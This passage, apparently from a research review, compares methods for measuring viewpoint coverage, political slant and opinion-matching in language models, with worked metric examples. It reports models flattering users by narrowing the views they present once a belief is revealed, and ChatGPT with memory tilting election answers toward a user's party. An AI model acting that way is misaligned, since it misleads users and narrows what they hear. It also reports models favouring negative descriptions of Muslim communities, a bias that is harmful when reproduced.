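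The threshold is also stricter than the definition of coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a view as covered if most of the people who hold it feel represented. If three people give ratings of 4, 4 and 3, two of them feel represented, but the average is 3.67, so the view does not count as covered. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried thresholds down to 3.6 and found that the three highest-scoring models stayed the same. This supports the ranking more than the scores themselves, since a lower threshold can only raise the scores.

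Another difficulty is that coverage counts every group equally, whatever its size. On the question about conversion therapy for gay people, the algorithm found 13 views among what appear to be 61 participants. Claude's answer covered two of them, for a coverage of 0.154, but those two groups contained 82% of the participants. The other 11 groups must then have had one member each. On whether Russia is an ally, Claude covered four of eight views, but only about 7% of participants held those four. One participant in 61 is not a significant swath of the population, and a person whose votes match nobody else's may have an unusual opinion or may have voted on too few statements for the algorithm to place them.

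The weighted average of 0.48 means that, on a typical question, about half the participants belonged to a group that felt mostly represented by a given model's answer.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues defend the groups by pointing out that members approved of one another's statements 85% of the time and of outsiders' statements 49%. This is weaker support than it seems, because the algorithm formed the groups from the same votes.

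A model's rank also depends on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 the lowest (0.219). On the questions about values and everyday life, DeepSeek V3 came first with 0.492 and o4-mini second to last with 0.395. Developers who tested only one kind of question could pick a model that ranks low on the other.

### Coverage and perceived neutrality

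An answer can seem neutral and still leave out most of the views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study of perceived political slant by Westwood and colleagues, using the seven models and 15 questions that appeared in both. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted towards the Democrats, and the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer may look neutral because it omits minority views, while an answer that includes more views may give readers more to object to.

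Seven models are too few to establish that coverage and neutrality are negatively correlated. If they were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as the one observed would arise by chance about 36% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.89 to 0.50, so the true correlation could be positive.

The threshold might also produce such a pattern. On gun control, o4-mini was the only model to satisfy the 61% who wanted stricter laws. An answer that leaned towards their view would be more likely to reach an average of 4 in that group, and other readers would be more likely to call it slanted. Both sides gave similar approval to the balanced answers that Stray and colleagues tested, which is some evidence that people do not generally mistake an answer that covers a range of views for a biased one.

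### Newer models and an automated judge

Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried to predict them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave it a participant's written statement and that person's ratings of other answers to the same question, and asked it to predict the person's rating of a new answer. On the political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the person's other ratings was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.70 points. But Gemini's predictions ranked the eight models in much the same order as the human ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

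The researchers then used this method on three models released after the human study. Grok 4 scored 0.35 on the political questions, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all 11 models. These figures are provisional because the automated judge had overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage by 0.10, and an error of that size could move a model several places in the ranking.

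### Counting claims instead of people

Researchers can also compare an answer with the arguments people have made, without asking anyone how the answer makes them feel. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces PluralEval, a method that breaks people's free-form responses to a question into small, non-overlapping claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. The researchers apply it to WildSCOPE, a dataset they assembled from natural discussions on several kinds of subject.

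Suppose a discussion of compulsory voting contains ten distinct claims, including that fines would fall hardest on the poor and that voters could hand in a blank ballot. An answer that includes four of them covers 40%. Adding a paragraph for the other side does not lower this score, though it might lower people's ratings of how well the answer represents them. A program could also count an argument that the answer mentions only to dismiss, even though people who hold that view may not feel represented.

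Neither method can detect a view that nobody contributed. Wu and Bodhwani make this point about both benchmarks and recommend that researchers name the population behind each set of views. The OvertonBench window on gun control covers American opinion, and the groups would probably differ in Sweden or Japan. Public discussions also have gaps, because people with unpopular opinions may stay silent and people with no opinion rarely write.

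Mundada and colleagues also found that coverage falls once the user reveals a belief. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what a user appears to think. Someone who asks "Should voting be compulsory?" may get a fuller range than someone who first says he has always strongly opposed it. This is a serious problem for the argument that range answers are valuable because they expose people to reasons they have not considered. People with settled opinions would see the fewest of those reasons.

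### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* published an audit of six models using political questions that researchers designed, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. 문 (2026), in *AI 정치성향, 챗GPT ‘좌편향’…제미나이만 ‘중립’*, adds that the newspaper turned personalisation off and asked each question five times. It also told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. 문 reports 20 questions, but the published percentages fit 30 better, since OpenAI's model took an exclusively right-leaning position only once and the published figure for this was 3%.

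The Post sorted answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time and presented both sides in the other 57% of its answers. Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 33%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning answers 50% of the time and right-leaning ones far less often. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both sides in 93% of its answers.

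The 30-word limit makes it harder to present the range of views. An assistant could still write, "Supporters say compulsory voting raises turnout and makes parliaments heed everyone. Opponents say the right to vote includes the right to abstain." That takes 22 words, which leaves no room for blank ballots, fines or automatic registration. A model might also reasonably treat the limit as a request for a verdict. Gemini's result shows that two-sided answers were possible under the limit, so the differences between models are informative. But the 80% figure is a much poorer guide to what GPT-5.5 writes without a length limit.

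Presenting both sides did not always make an answer better. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the American economy. The Post's scheme counts this as balance, but most people would call it false balance. The Decoder raises the same concern, noting that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. A one-sided answer may be right on such questions, so the ideal score on the audit is unknown but probably below 100%.

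On other questions the one-sidedness is harder to defend. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued only against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades. GPT-5.5 also backed a single-payer health system and higher taxes on the wealthy. Both sides of these disputes have respectable arguments, and 30 words would have been enough to give one from each.

### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

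Many people ask assistants to write for them, and a model may treat an issue differently in a speech than in a reply to a direct question. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested this before the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from popular Swedish voting guides, which match users with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a social media caption, in neutral, positive and negative wordings. Across six models, this made 148,302 requests, 98.7% of which yielded usable texts.

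Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified every text as only in favour of the proposal, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. Bruinsma and colleagues planned for two people to check 540 of the labels but released the results before the check was finished.

With neutral wording, OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest was by far the most balanced model. At least half of its texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals. The same was true of Grok 4.3 on only nine proposals, and on 50 proposals at least half of its texts argued only in favour. No model mostly opposed any proposal.

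The wording of the requests probably explains much of that last result. In the paper's example of a neutral request, the user asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that writes only in favour of the euro has done what the user asked. The results on gender recognition also suggest that models tend to go along with whatever proposal they are given. On a scale from −2 (only against) to 2 (only in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed.

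Grok did not follow this pattern and took the conservative side both times, scoring −0.46 on the third legal gender and 1.92 on repeal. It was also more supportive than the other models of a ban on burqas in public and of deportation for minor offences. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored 1.22, while the others averaged almost zero. Because every model received the same requests, leading wording cannot explain why Grok differed.

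An average close to zero may hide many one-sided texts. Grok's score on a third legal gender came from 12 texts wholly or mostly in favour, 25 neutral ones and 37 wholly or mostly against. A user who asked for one text had about a one-in-three chance of getting a neutral one, though this varied by task. Bruinsma and colleagues sent each request only once, so their study does not show how often repeating a request would change the stance.

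They also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the models as often ending up near the middle of Swedish politics.

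The distance measure gives only limited support for this. The voting guides code each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no neutral option. A model that always wrote neutral text would be one point from a party that merely agreed or disagreed with each proposal, and two points from a party that completely agreed or disagreed with each one. Closeness to a party therefore depends partly on how firmly the party answers, whichever side it takes. The scores on particular proposals are more informative than the overall distances.

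### When ChatGPT remembers the user

The Swedish study and the Post's audit both tested models without a user's history, but the versions people use may remember earlier conversations. In the last four days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) studied 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) presents the preliminary results.

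Participants installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT questions from their own accounts about the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even without memory, so the researchers had to compare the effect of memory with the difference between the two answers given without it. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans) without being told whether memory had been on.

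Memory made a small difference to the slant of answers. The gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without it was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two answers without it, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is about the shift that would result if one answer in twelve moved one point towards the participant's side and the others stayed the same.

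The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only two of 576 answers to questions that asked for voting advice. CITP found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and thinks the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. This tailoring is hard for users to notice because each sees only their own version. It also conflicts with OpenAI's October rules, which forbid it unless the user asks for it.

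These findings point in the same direction as the drop in coverage that Mundada and colleagues found, but CITP measured slant rather than coverage, and an answer can lean slightly towards one party while still including the other's arguments. The users in the CITP study may also never have told ChatGPT their politics, which would leave it little to adapt to. A stronger test would compare coverage for people whose stored memories clearly reveal a position.

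### The developers' own tests

Anthropic tests its models for even-handedness with a method it calls paired prompts. It gives a model two requests on the same subject from opposite political perspectives, such as one in favour of the Democrats' health policies and one in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the answers and counts them as even-handed if they are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three full paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

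Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports even-handedness scores from 1,350 prompt pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The latest available Claude scores, from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), are 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

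These scores don't measure how much of the range a user sees. A model would score as perfectly even-handed if it wrote equally good one-sided essays for and against compulsory voting on request, even though each reader would see only one side. Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views, and the results were much lower. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 46% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 35%, Grok 4 34% and Llama 4 31%. Low figures are not necessarily a fault, because many of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay or a funny story, and a user who wants one side argued may not want repeated caveats.

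Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it used Claude to grade Claude and its competitors. But it published the prompts and the grading instructions, two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgements of even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The agreement between the models shows that the scores are consistent, though both models might miss something that people would notice.

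The comparison between companies is less reliable because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with standing instructions written by their developers, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic found that such instructions can appreciably affect even-handedness, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect its lack of them. The test also focused mainly on American politics and covered only single replies.

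In *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to heavily charged in either direction. A model graded the answers for five faults: presenting political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side more than the other, escalating the user's charged language, dismissing the user's viewpoint and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias.

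That last figure is less impressive than it sounds because most requests to ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a thousand were political and 5% of those were biased, only 0.005% of all replies would be biased. For someone asking about compulsory voting, the relevant figure is the share of political replies that are biased. One-sided coverage is also only one of the five faults, so a good overall score doesn't guarantee a wide range of views.

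### Why the results disagree

The four developers whose models appear in most of these tests rank differently in each one.

| Developer | Post audit: answers that were not one-sided | Swedish study: proposals with mostly neutral texts | Anthropic's test: even-handedness | OvertonBench: coverage on political questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17% (GPT-5.5) | 77 of 107 (GPT Chat Latest) | 89% (GPT-5) | 0.33 (GPT-5.1) |
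| Google | 93% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 of 107 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.19 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 57% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 31 of 107 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.23 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| xAI | 27% (Grok 4.3) | 9 of 107 (Grok 4.3) | 96% (Grok 4) | 0.35 (Grok 4) |

Companies rank differently depending on the evaluation. OpenAI is last in the Post's audit but first in the Swedish study. Google is first in the Post's audit and last in OvertonBench, where xAI leads.

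Different model versions explain only some of this, since the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was nearly always even-handed in Anthropic's test but mostly neutral on only 43 of 107 proposals in the Swedish study. These results are compatible because a model that argues well for whichever side the user names is even-handed without being neutral. The Swedish study also found that Gemini took the requested side 93% of the time when the wording was positive and 99% when it was negative.

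The tasks and the length of the answers probably account for much of OpenAI's reversal. The Post asked questions and allowed 30 words, while the Swedish study asked for texts of up to 1,024 tokens, enough to argue for a proposal and still discuss objections over several paragraphs. In the approval study by Stray and colleagues, GPT-5.4's default answers to American controversies also scored closer to a balanced answer than to a one-sided one. It seems unlikely that OpenAI's next model stopped giving balanced answers on American issues while the company's chat model still gave them on Swedish ones. The word limit is a likelier cause, though the countries and languages differ too.

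How a study labels answers also matters. A text that argues for compulsory voting in four paragraphs and gives the objections in a fifth could count as presenting both sides under the Post's scheme, but would count as "mostly in favour" under the Swedish one. The Swedish "neutral or ambivalent" category also includes texts that are merely descriptive or unclear, so a vague paragraph about the history of elections would count as neutral even though it presents no view. PluralEval would give the same paragraph almost no credit.

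A model could present both sides nearly every time, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did for the Post, and still cover only a small part of the full range of views. The political questions in OvertonBench had 9.6 views on average. An answer that fully satisfied two groups on a question with ten views would have a coverage of 0.2, close to Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.19. Whether low coverage matters depends on whether the missing views are real alternatives, such as automatic registration, or the votes of one participant who matched nobody else.

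An answer on compulsory voting with one paragraph for each side would therefore do well in the Post's audit and in the Swedish study. PluralEval might find four of ten claims in it. In OvertonBench, it would cover two views if supporters and opponents each rated it 4.1 on average, and none if each rated it 3.9.

Researchers could easily separate these causes by putting the Post's questions to one version of each model, with and without the word limit, and scoring the same answers by each method. If GPT-5.5 gave both sides when it had 200 words, the Post's result would mainly concern short answers. Short answers still matter because people often read them on a phone or hear them through a speaker, and many will never ask for the longer version.

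## Whose opinions to match, and how well models match them

An assistant can present every reasonable view and still misrepresent how common each one is. To match a population's opinions, it also has to get those frequencies right, and they depend on which people its developer counts.

### Choosing the reference population

Suppose the invented country has 100 million adults, 60% of whom oppose compulsory voting. A neighbouring country with the same language has 10 million adults. It already has compulsory voting, and only 20% of its adults oppose it. The assistant's users in the larger country are younger than average, and 48% of them oppose compulsory voting.

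| Reference population | Share opposed |
|---|---|
| Adults in the larger country | 60% |
| Adults in both countries (everyone who speaks the language) | 56% |
| The assistant's users in the larger country | 48% |
| Both countries, with equal weight for each | 40% |

All four figures could come from flawless surveys, but an assistant built to match opinion would mostly oppose compulsory voting if its developer chose either of the first two populations, and mostly support it if the developer chose either of the other two.

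On questions about a country's laws, matching the opinions of its citizens is probably the easiest choice to defend, because they have to live under those laws. But the assistant must then work out which country the user has in mind, since someone in Sweden may be asking about Australia. Many moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, aren't about any particular country.

Language is easier to detect, but it groups people who may have little else in common. Spanish speakers include people in Spain, Mexico and Chile, while Singaporeans answer surveys in several languages. Matching the assistant's users leaves out everyone who doesn't use it. It also makes the target unstable, because people who dislike the answers may stop using the assistant. A developer who wants to match everyone in the world must decide whether to give equal weight to each person or each country. If each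 person counts equally, India and China supply more than a third of the total.

A model can also match the chosen population exactly while being wrong about every group in it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose between two options. Option A has 80% support in one group and 20% in the other, but the model reverses these figures. The people and the model both choose A half the time overall, so the total variation distance between them is 0 for the whole population, although it is 0.6 within each group.

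This error would matter if a campaign used the model to predict how one group would react, or if an assistant based its answer to each user on the split of opinion in that user's own group. It would do no harm in an assistant that based its answers to everyone on the overall split.

Checking every group separately requires a lot of data. In a survey of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 5% of the population has about 50 respondents. If 60% of the group oppose compulsory voting, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about seven percentage points. Dividing the group by age and sex might leave ten people in each part and a standard error of about 15 points. A developer who matched a model to such small groups would largely be matching noise. Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, which pulls estimates for small groups towards those for larger ones, as long as researchers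 state the assumptions behind it.

### Measuring the distance

The Jensen–Shannon distance, which Sorensen and colleagues used to compare models before and after alignment training, measures how far two distributions are from their average. If P is the population's distribution, Q is the model's and M = (P + Q)/2, the distance is

√( ½ Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y)/M(y)) )

Suppose a model always answers no, while the country is split 60% no to 40% yes. Then M is 80% no and 20% yes. The first sum is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.2), or 0.151, and the second is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.322. Half their total is 0.236, and its square root is 0.49.

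A model that splits its answers evenly is at a distance of only 0.09. Its answers don't show which side is larger, but it scores far better than the model that always gives the majority's answer. These distances depend on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, they would be 0.07 for the even split and 0.40 for the majority answer, so numbers from different studies may not be comparable.

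Many surveys ask people to choose from an ordered scale, which the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores. The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the probability by one step on the scale costs 1. If F(k) is the share of answers at or below option k, and there are N options, the distance is

W = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

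Researchers often convert this into a similarity score, 1 − W/(N − 1), which is 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a more detailed survey finds that 35% of people strongly oppose compulsory voting, 25% somewhat oppose it, 25% somewhat support it and 15% strongly support it.

| Model's answers | Jensen–Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "somewhat oppose" | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
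| Always "somewhat support" | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| Evenly split among the four options | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The first two models have the same Jensen–Shannon distance because each always picks an option that 25% of people chose. The Wasserstein distance is smaller for the model on the majority's side. An even split scores far better than either model on both measures.

A range answer has no place on these scales. If researchers count it as a separate category, an assistant that always gives it is at the maximum total variation distance of 1 from the public. If they discard such answers as missing, an assistant that gives a range answer 90% of the time and otherwise says no gets the same score as one that always says no. They could also treat a range answer as the midpoint of the scale, although describing two positions is different from holding a view halfway between them. In the example,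 an assistant that always gives a range answer would then be at a Wasserstein distance of 1.00, further from the public than one that always answers "somewhat oppose".

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem by making the model pick an option. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) compared multiple-choice, agreement-scale and free-text versions of the same questions, using another model to sort the free-text answers into the original options. The format substantially changed the results. One question was about a boy who feared failing maths and a girl who found the class too easy. When asked who was bad at maths, Google's Gemma 12B chose "undetermined" from a list but wrote "The boy" when it had no list.

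### The first tests against opinion surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave to each option letter and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. They then compared the resulting distribution with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups, using the similarity score based on the Wasserstein distance. They left out refusals, which they compared separately.

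All nine models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, were further from the American public than any of the 60 groups was. Most were about as far from it as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The base models came closest to moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic people. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. None of the models represented people over 65, widowed people or Mormons well.

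OpenAI's text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers resembled the most common views among liberals and moderates. Comparing only the most popular answers would have suggested that it represented Democrats well, even though it left out the views of Democrats who disagreed with the rest of their party.

A model may also have scored well without knowing much about each group's opinions. OpenAI's ada, a small early base model, scored higher than the other eight models with every political and income group that Santurkar and colleagues report. But when they named a group in the prompt, every model except ada matched that group somewhat better. This would make sense if ada spread its probabilities widely across the answers and knew little about what each group believed. The models that improved still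 represented some groups better than others.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They scored the similarity between the answers of one of Anthropic's models and those of each country's respondents as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

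The model was also far more certain than people on some questions. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers closest to those of people who speak those languages. Naming a country in the prompt moved its answers towards those of people in that country, though the answers sometimes relied on stereotypes.

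### World and Asian surveys since then

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5, on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each model what percentage of people would choose each option, then compared its answers with survey results from 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average similarity score, 0.86. No model was close to every country, and none could be without a country in the prompt, because opinion differs between countries.

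The pattern from 2023 largely persisted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but only 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. It scored 0.82 for China when questioned in English. DeepSeek-R1 fitted the United States about as well as a baseline that used the average of human opinion, some developed countries better, and most countries worse. Across three editions of the survey, models were closest to the most recent opinions, which is some reassurance that they are not simply reproducing old attitudes.

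Unlike the 2023 study, this one found that asking in the local language usually helped, improving the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons across ten countries. For China, switching from English to Chinese raised the average score from 0.81 to 0.84. Naming the country in an English prompt had about the same effect, and doing both raised the score to 0.86. However, GPT-5's match with Germany barely changed when the prompts were in German. The newer study also used percentages stated by the models instead of the probabilities of option letters, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from better models.

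*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to each survey answer with people's answers to Pew surveys in 12 Asian countries and territories. It tested models including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in English and in local languages. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but consistently misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Describing the respondent's demographic group or using a local language narrowed these gaps but didn't close them. A good average across many subjects can therefore hide a poor match on religion, which many people care about deeply.

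### What a model states and what it answers

*CogGym* found a gap between predicting how people's answers split and reproducing that split, and the gap also appears in simpler tasks. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked them to simulate a toss. The probabilities the models gave to heads and tails were often far from those in the prompt. The results were much closer when the models instead stated the distribution or wrote out a sequence of 30 tosses.

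They then tested how closely the same three methods match various groups' answers to questions about politics, culture and books. The table gives the average total variation distance from people's answers.

| Method | GPT-4 | Anthropic's Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| A sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Probabilities of the option letters | 0.550 | not reported | 0.495 |

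The letter probabilities of GPT-4 and Llama 3 did worse than an even split among the options, which scores 0.363. Adjusting the temperature reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.273, so much of its error came from putting too much probability on a few options. The same correction barely helped Llama 3, which suggests that it also favoured the wrong options.

Meister and colleagues call the extra error in the sequences the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Opus. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be an average distance of 0.115 from it.

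This suggests a better way to build a matching assistant. Software could get the percentages from the model, use an ordinary random number generator to pick a side in those proportions, and then prompt the model to argue for that side. Operators would still depend on the model's estimates, though not on its own randomness, and a distance of 0.23 means nearly a quarter of the probability is on the wrong options.

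In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), who also ran the 66-country test, asked three open models what percentage of people in each country would choose each answer. On 37% of the World Values Survey questions, the answer a model said was most common differed from the one it was most likely to choose when answering the question. For example, a model might say that most people in a country oppose a policy, but support the policy when asked to answer as one of them.

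The stated percentages matched people's answers better overall than the models' own answers did, with average scores of 0.84 to 0.88 compared with 0.77 to 0.80. Both were about equally good at identifying the most popular answer, but the stated percentages did better because their spread was closer to that of people's answers. People's answers had an average entropy of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means that every answer is the same and 1 means an even split. The stated percentages were slightly more evenly spread, at 0.83 to 0.87, while the models' own answers were much more concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

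A flat estimate will automatically appear to match a population whose opinions are evenly divided. It scores 0.90 against the four-way division in the earlier example. It would score 0.99 against a country divided 26, 25, 25 and 24 percent, but only 0.64 against one divided 70, 20, 7 and 3 percent.

This probably explains why models matched Mongolia surprisingly well in the 2025 study. The researchers suggested then that the models might have learned about Mongolia indirectly, for instance from regional media. In the later study, Mongolia ranked second of 66 for OLMo 3.1, which was trained on hardly any Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues now attribute the high rank to Mongolian opinion being nearly uniform on these questions. The earlier study already contained some evidence for this, since its baseline, the average of human opinion, fitted Mongolia better than DeepSeek-R1 did.

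Their solution is to mix a model's stated percentages with its answer probabilities, choosing the weights so that the mixture's top option is usually the answer the model would give. Across six models and three datasets, the two matched 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. The average distance from human opinion rose from 0.29 to 0.34, and Mongolia fell to tenth place for OLMo. The mixture describes the model more accurately, but it doesn't change what users read. Reporting how an even split scores for each country would also help with comparisons between countries.

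### Training on survey data

Developers can also train a model directly on survey results. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used 3,229 questions from Pew's American surveys, with separate results for groups defined by traits such as region, income and party. For each question q and group g, the model pays a penalty of

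Σ p_H(y | q, g) ln( p_H(y | q, g) / p_M(y | q, g) )

where p_H is the share of the group that chose answer y and p_M is the model's probability for it. As in pretraining, the penalty is lowest when the probabilities equal the frequencies. Here, though, the frequencies come from a survey designed to represent the population instead of from whatever people have written on the web.

They tested the trained models on OpinionQA, whose surveys they had kept out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The figures below are Wasserstein distances, averaged over 22 groups.

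| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B after survey training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A new sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Even a new sample of people would not match the survey perfectly, so the last row is a realistic floor. Prompting closed about 27% of the gap between an even split and this floor on both tests. Training closed 57% of it on OpinionQA and 64% on the General Social Survey. Suh and colleagues report that training cut the distance from the survey results by 32 to 46% compared with the best alternatives across the four models they tested. Modular Pluralism, which combines small community models, scored 0.285 on OpinionQA, worse than an even split.

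This is good evidence that the training carries over to new questions and to groups of different sizes, at least within the United States. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found improvements on countries and questions absent from training, but new questions were somewhat harder to predict than new countries. That is a drawback for pollsters, who mainly want predictions for questions nobody has asked yet.

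A test on a much smaller model shows that part of the gain can come from spreading answers out. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B on part of OpinionQA, which reduced the mean Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Choosing a single temperature for all questions, with no further training, reduced the distance to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement was available without teaching the model anything about particular opinions.

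Jo also found that training on one topic helped more with another when the two were closely related, such as politics and trust in institutions. But a version trained to reproduce how people answer questions on the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability. Developers who wanted an assistant to match public opinion would therefore need to check its performance on unrelated tasks, or keep a separate model for estimating opinion.

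### When a group becomes a stereotype

Naming a group in the prompt can replace one error with another. Durmus and colleagues asked Anthropic's model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%, and the model cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity as justification. Only about 31% of Russians had given that answer, so the model went from 30 percentage points too low to 43 too high. It also gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42% of Russians had chosen it.

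The model shifted in a plausible direction, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether it became more conservative. Suppose 55% of people in the countryside and 45% in cities oppose compulsory voting, and the two groups are equal in size. A model that put these figures at 90% and 10% would get the overall split right and correctly show more opposition in the countryside, but it would turn a 10-point gap into an 80-point one.

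A model can miss a small minority within a group even when the total variation distance is low. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, but the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the third answer.

When Shankar and colleagues gave models paired statements about religious communities, the models consistently rated negative descriptions of Sunni and Shia Muslims as more plausible than positive ones. An opinion-matching assistant built on such a model could present prejudice as a measurement of what these communities are like or believe.

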